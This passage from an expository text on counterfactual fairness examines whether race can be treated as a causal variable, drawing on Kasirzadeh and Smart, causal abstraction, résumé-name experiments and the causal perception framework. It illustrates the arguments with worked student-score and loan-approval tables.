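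If races do not exist, a counterfactual has no race to change. They argue that if race is a social position, an analyst arguably cannot vary it separately from the purpose of fighting injustice. That leaves the biological view, which they reject as scientifically outdated, so counterfactual fairness would rest on a false theory of race.

The step about social position is the weakest, because a social position can have causes and effects, and people can ask what would have happened to someone who occupied a different one. Kasirzadeh and Smart also misdescribe counterfactual fairness as changing the attribute while everything else about the person stays the same, which is an attribute flip.

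They also raise a question that does apply to the definition. If only the things that don't depend on race stay constant, how does anyone know which things those are? In the student model, U is preparation, and the equations make it independent of A. A real student's preparation depends partly on her family, school and neighbourhood, so someone has to decide how much of it she would have kept if her race had been different.

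Judea Pearl argues that people agree about which imagined worlds are close to the real one because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions, and that even a shared psychology would not settle an ethical choice.

### Race as shorthand for several changes

Kusner and colleagues treat race and similar variables as simplifications of complex events. On their view, setting A to another value is shorthand for several more specific interventions at a particular time. Each might be possible alone, even if nobody could carry out all of them together. Practical impossibility is not a serious problem in itself, since researchers can estimate the effects of smoking even though they may not force people to smoke.

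It is unclear which interventions the shorthand stands for. Suppose group 1 loses ten points on the entrance test, six because of worse schools and four because of teachers' low expectations. The table shows what happens to the student in group 1 who scored 65 when different things change. In every row, the application form now records her as a member of group 0.

| What else changes | Her score | Gap for 2X + 20A − 75 | Gap for 1.5X − 32.5 (unaware) |
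|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 20 | 0 |
| Teachers' expectations | 69 | 12 | 6 |
| Schools | 71 | 8 | 9 |
| Both | 75 | 0 | 15 |

The shorthand reply supports the last row. That row is the counterfactual in the fairness definition if group membership affects the score only through schools and expectations. A critic can accept that each of these changes makes sense and still ask why this list, rather than another, amounts to a change of race.

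The list can also include facts from before the student's birth. Kusner and colleagues say that if race is protected and the mother's race is one of its causes, the mother's race should be protected too. The counterfactual then changes her mother's race, and perhaps the home she grew up in. Some people would doubt that the counterfactual still describes the same student.

### Changing the name on an application

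Experiments that randomise the names on job applications change perceived race, which is one of these more specific interventions. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and that a better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses what this shows about race as a cause.

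Some researchers propose replacing race with perceived race in causal models. Mossé and colleagues object that perceived race has the same problem. If names and universities are part of what race is, then an employer's perception of race can't be separated from her perception of names and universities. Kasirzadeh and Smart similarly argue that nobody can say what perceived race is without first saying what race is.

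Even if these objections are right, the experiment shows that employers responded differently when the researchers changed the name. The dispute is over whether that difference measures an effect of race.

Even if it does, the experiment supports the attribute flip in the first row of the table. An attribute flip is a good test of whether an employer is prejudiced, but not of counterfactual fairness.

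### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues accept that social practices may partly constitute race, and argue that race can still be a cause. They put race in one causal model and the features that constitute it in another, more detailed one. A rule called an alignment specifies which combinations of those features count as which race.

Mossé and colleagues explain the idea with a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. An object can't change from red to blue without changing shade, but this isn't a problem if one model contains only color and the other only shade. The simpler color model is a good summary of the shade model if every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird. They call this causal consistency.

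This answers the claim that causal models cannot represent race at all, because modularity has to hold only within each model. But the effects of race may be less uniform than those of colour. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. The effect of race would then depend on which change the researcher makes or how she averages over several. Mossé and colleagues regard it as largely an empirical question whether the effects are similar enough for race to be a useful summary.

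They add that choosing what to change is partly a moral decision. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court considered an employer who had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The judges disagreed about whether sexual orientation should stay fixed when sex changes, which no experiment could have settled.

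Abstraction makes the counterfactual coherent, but it does not determine which detailed features would change for a particular student. A researcher still has to specify those features to apply the fairness definition.

### People with different causal models

Two people can agree on what race is and still disagree about its effects. In *Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024) use the term causal perception for cases where people interpret the same information differently because they have different SCMs in mind. In their example, two admissions officers must choose between applicants with equal test scores and grades. One believes that an applicant's neighbourhood directly affects test scores and the other does not, so they disagree about how an applicant would have scored had she grown up in a different neighbourhood. Officers can also agree on which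 variables affect which but disagree about the strength of an effect.

One of the law school's two experts thinks belonging to group 1 lowers X by ten points, and the other thinks it lowers X by four. For the predictor 2X + 20A − 75, the first expert finds no gap and the second finds a gap of 12 marks. For the unaware predictor 1.5X − 32.5, they find gaps of 15 and 6 marks, respectively. They therefore disagree about which predictor is fairer.

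*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) presents the first working version of the framework. It uses records of 1,000 German loan applicants, 300 of them for testing, and two computer models in place of loan officers. The models have the same causal graph, except that one includes a direct arrow from gender to credit risk. Each model approves applicants whose predicted chance of being a good risk is at least 70%.

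| Result | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Ranking accuracy (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Change in approvals if everyone were female instead of male, in percentage points | −45.0 | +9.7 |
| The same change, keeping each applicant's inferred background variables | −15.0 | +3.7 |

The models made different decisions about 65 of the 300 applicants, or 21.7%. Their accuracy was almost the same, so it gives little reason to prefer either model. Both were only slightly more accurate than guessing.

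These results show how one arrow can change decisions, but they don't show how two people would judge the same decision. The approval rates differ because each model made its own decisions. If both officers had looked at one list of approvals, they would have calculated the same difference between men and women whatever they believed about causes, and only their counterfactual judgements could have differed. A clearer experiment would give both models one fixed set of decisions and compare the counterfactual gaps.

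Whether the two models counted as disagreeing also depended on how Álvarez measured the distance between their predictions when gender was set for everyone. At a threshold of 0.1, the models agreed by Wasserstein-2 distance (0.039) but disagreed by total variation (0.428), which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Álvarez recommends reporting several distances and a range of thresholds.

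He treats each causal model as a worldview and does not assume that one of them is true. This suits disagreements about what sex or race includes, but it suits the two experts less well, because whether group membership lowers a score by four points or ten is a factual question. Data can help answer it if someone records the common cause that the second expert suspects.

### What the dispute changes in a test

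None of these arguments affects what a method does under stated equations. If a researcher relabelled A in the student model as "attached earlobes", every gap would stay the same, as would any fault in the program, and a method that needs 100,000 records would still need that many.

The dispute affects which reference models deserve belief. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a model's counterfactuals are true ones only if there is good reason to believe the model. For race or sex, plausible coefficients are not reason enough. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that developers state what they take the category to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable. A test should also state when the imagined change happens and which features change with it.

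A researcher can represent part of the disagreement in the reference model by replacing A with separate variables for the recorded group, schools and teachers' expectations. She can then report a gap for each combination of changes to these variables, as in the table of the student's scores. She still has to choose which combinations the predictor must pass, because the only linear predictor that passes them all gives everyone the same mark, as with the two experts' models.
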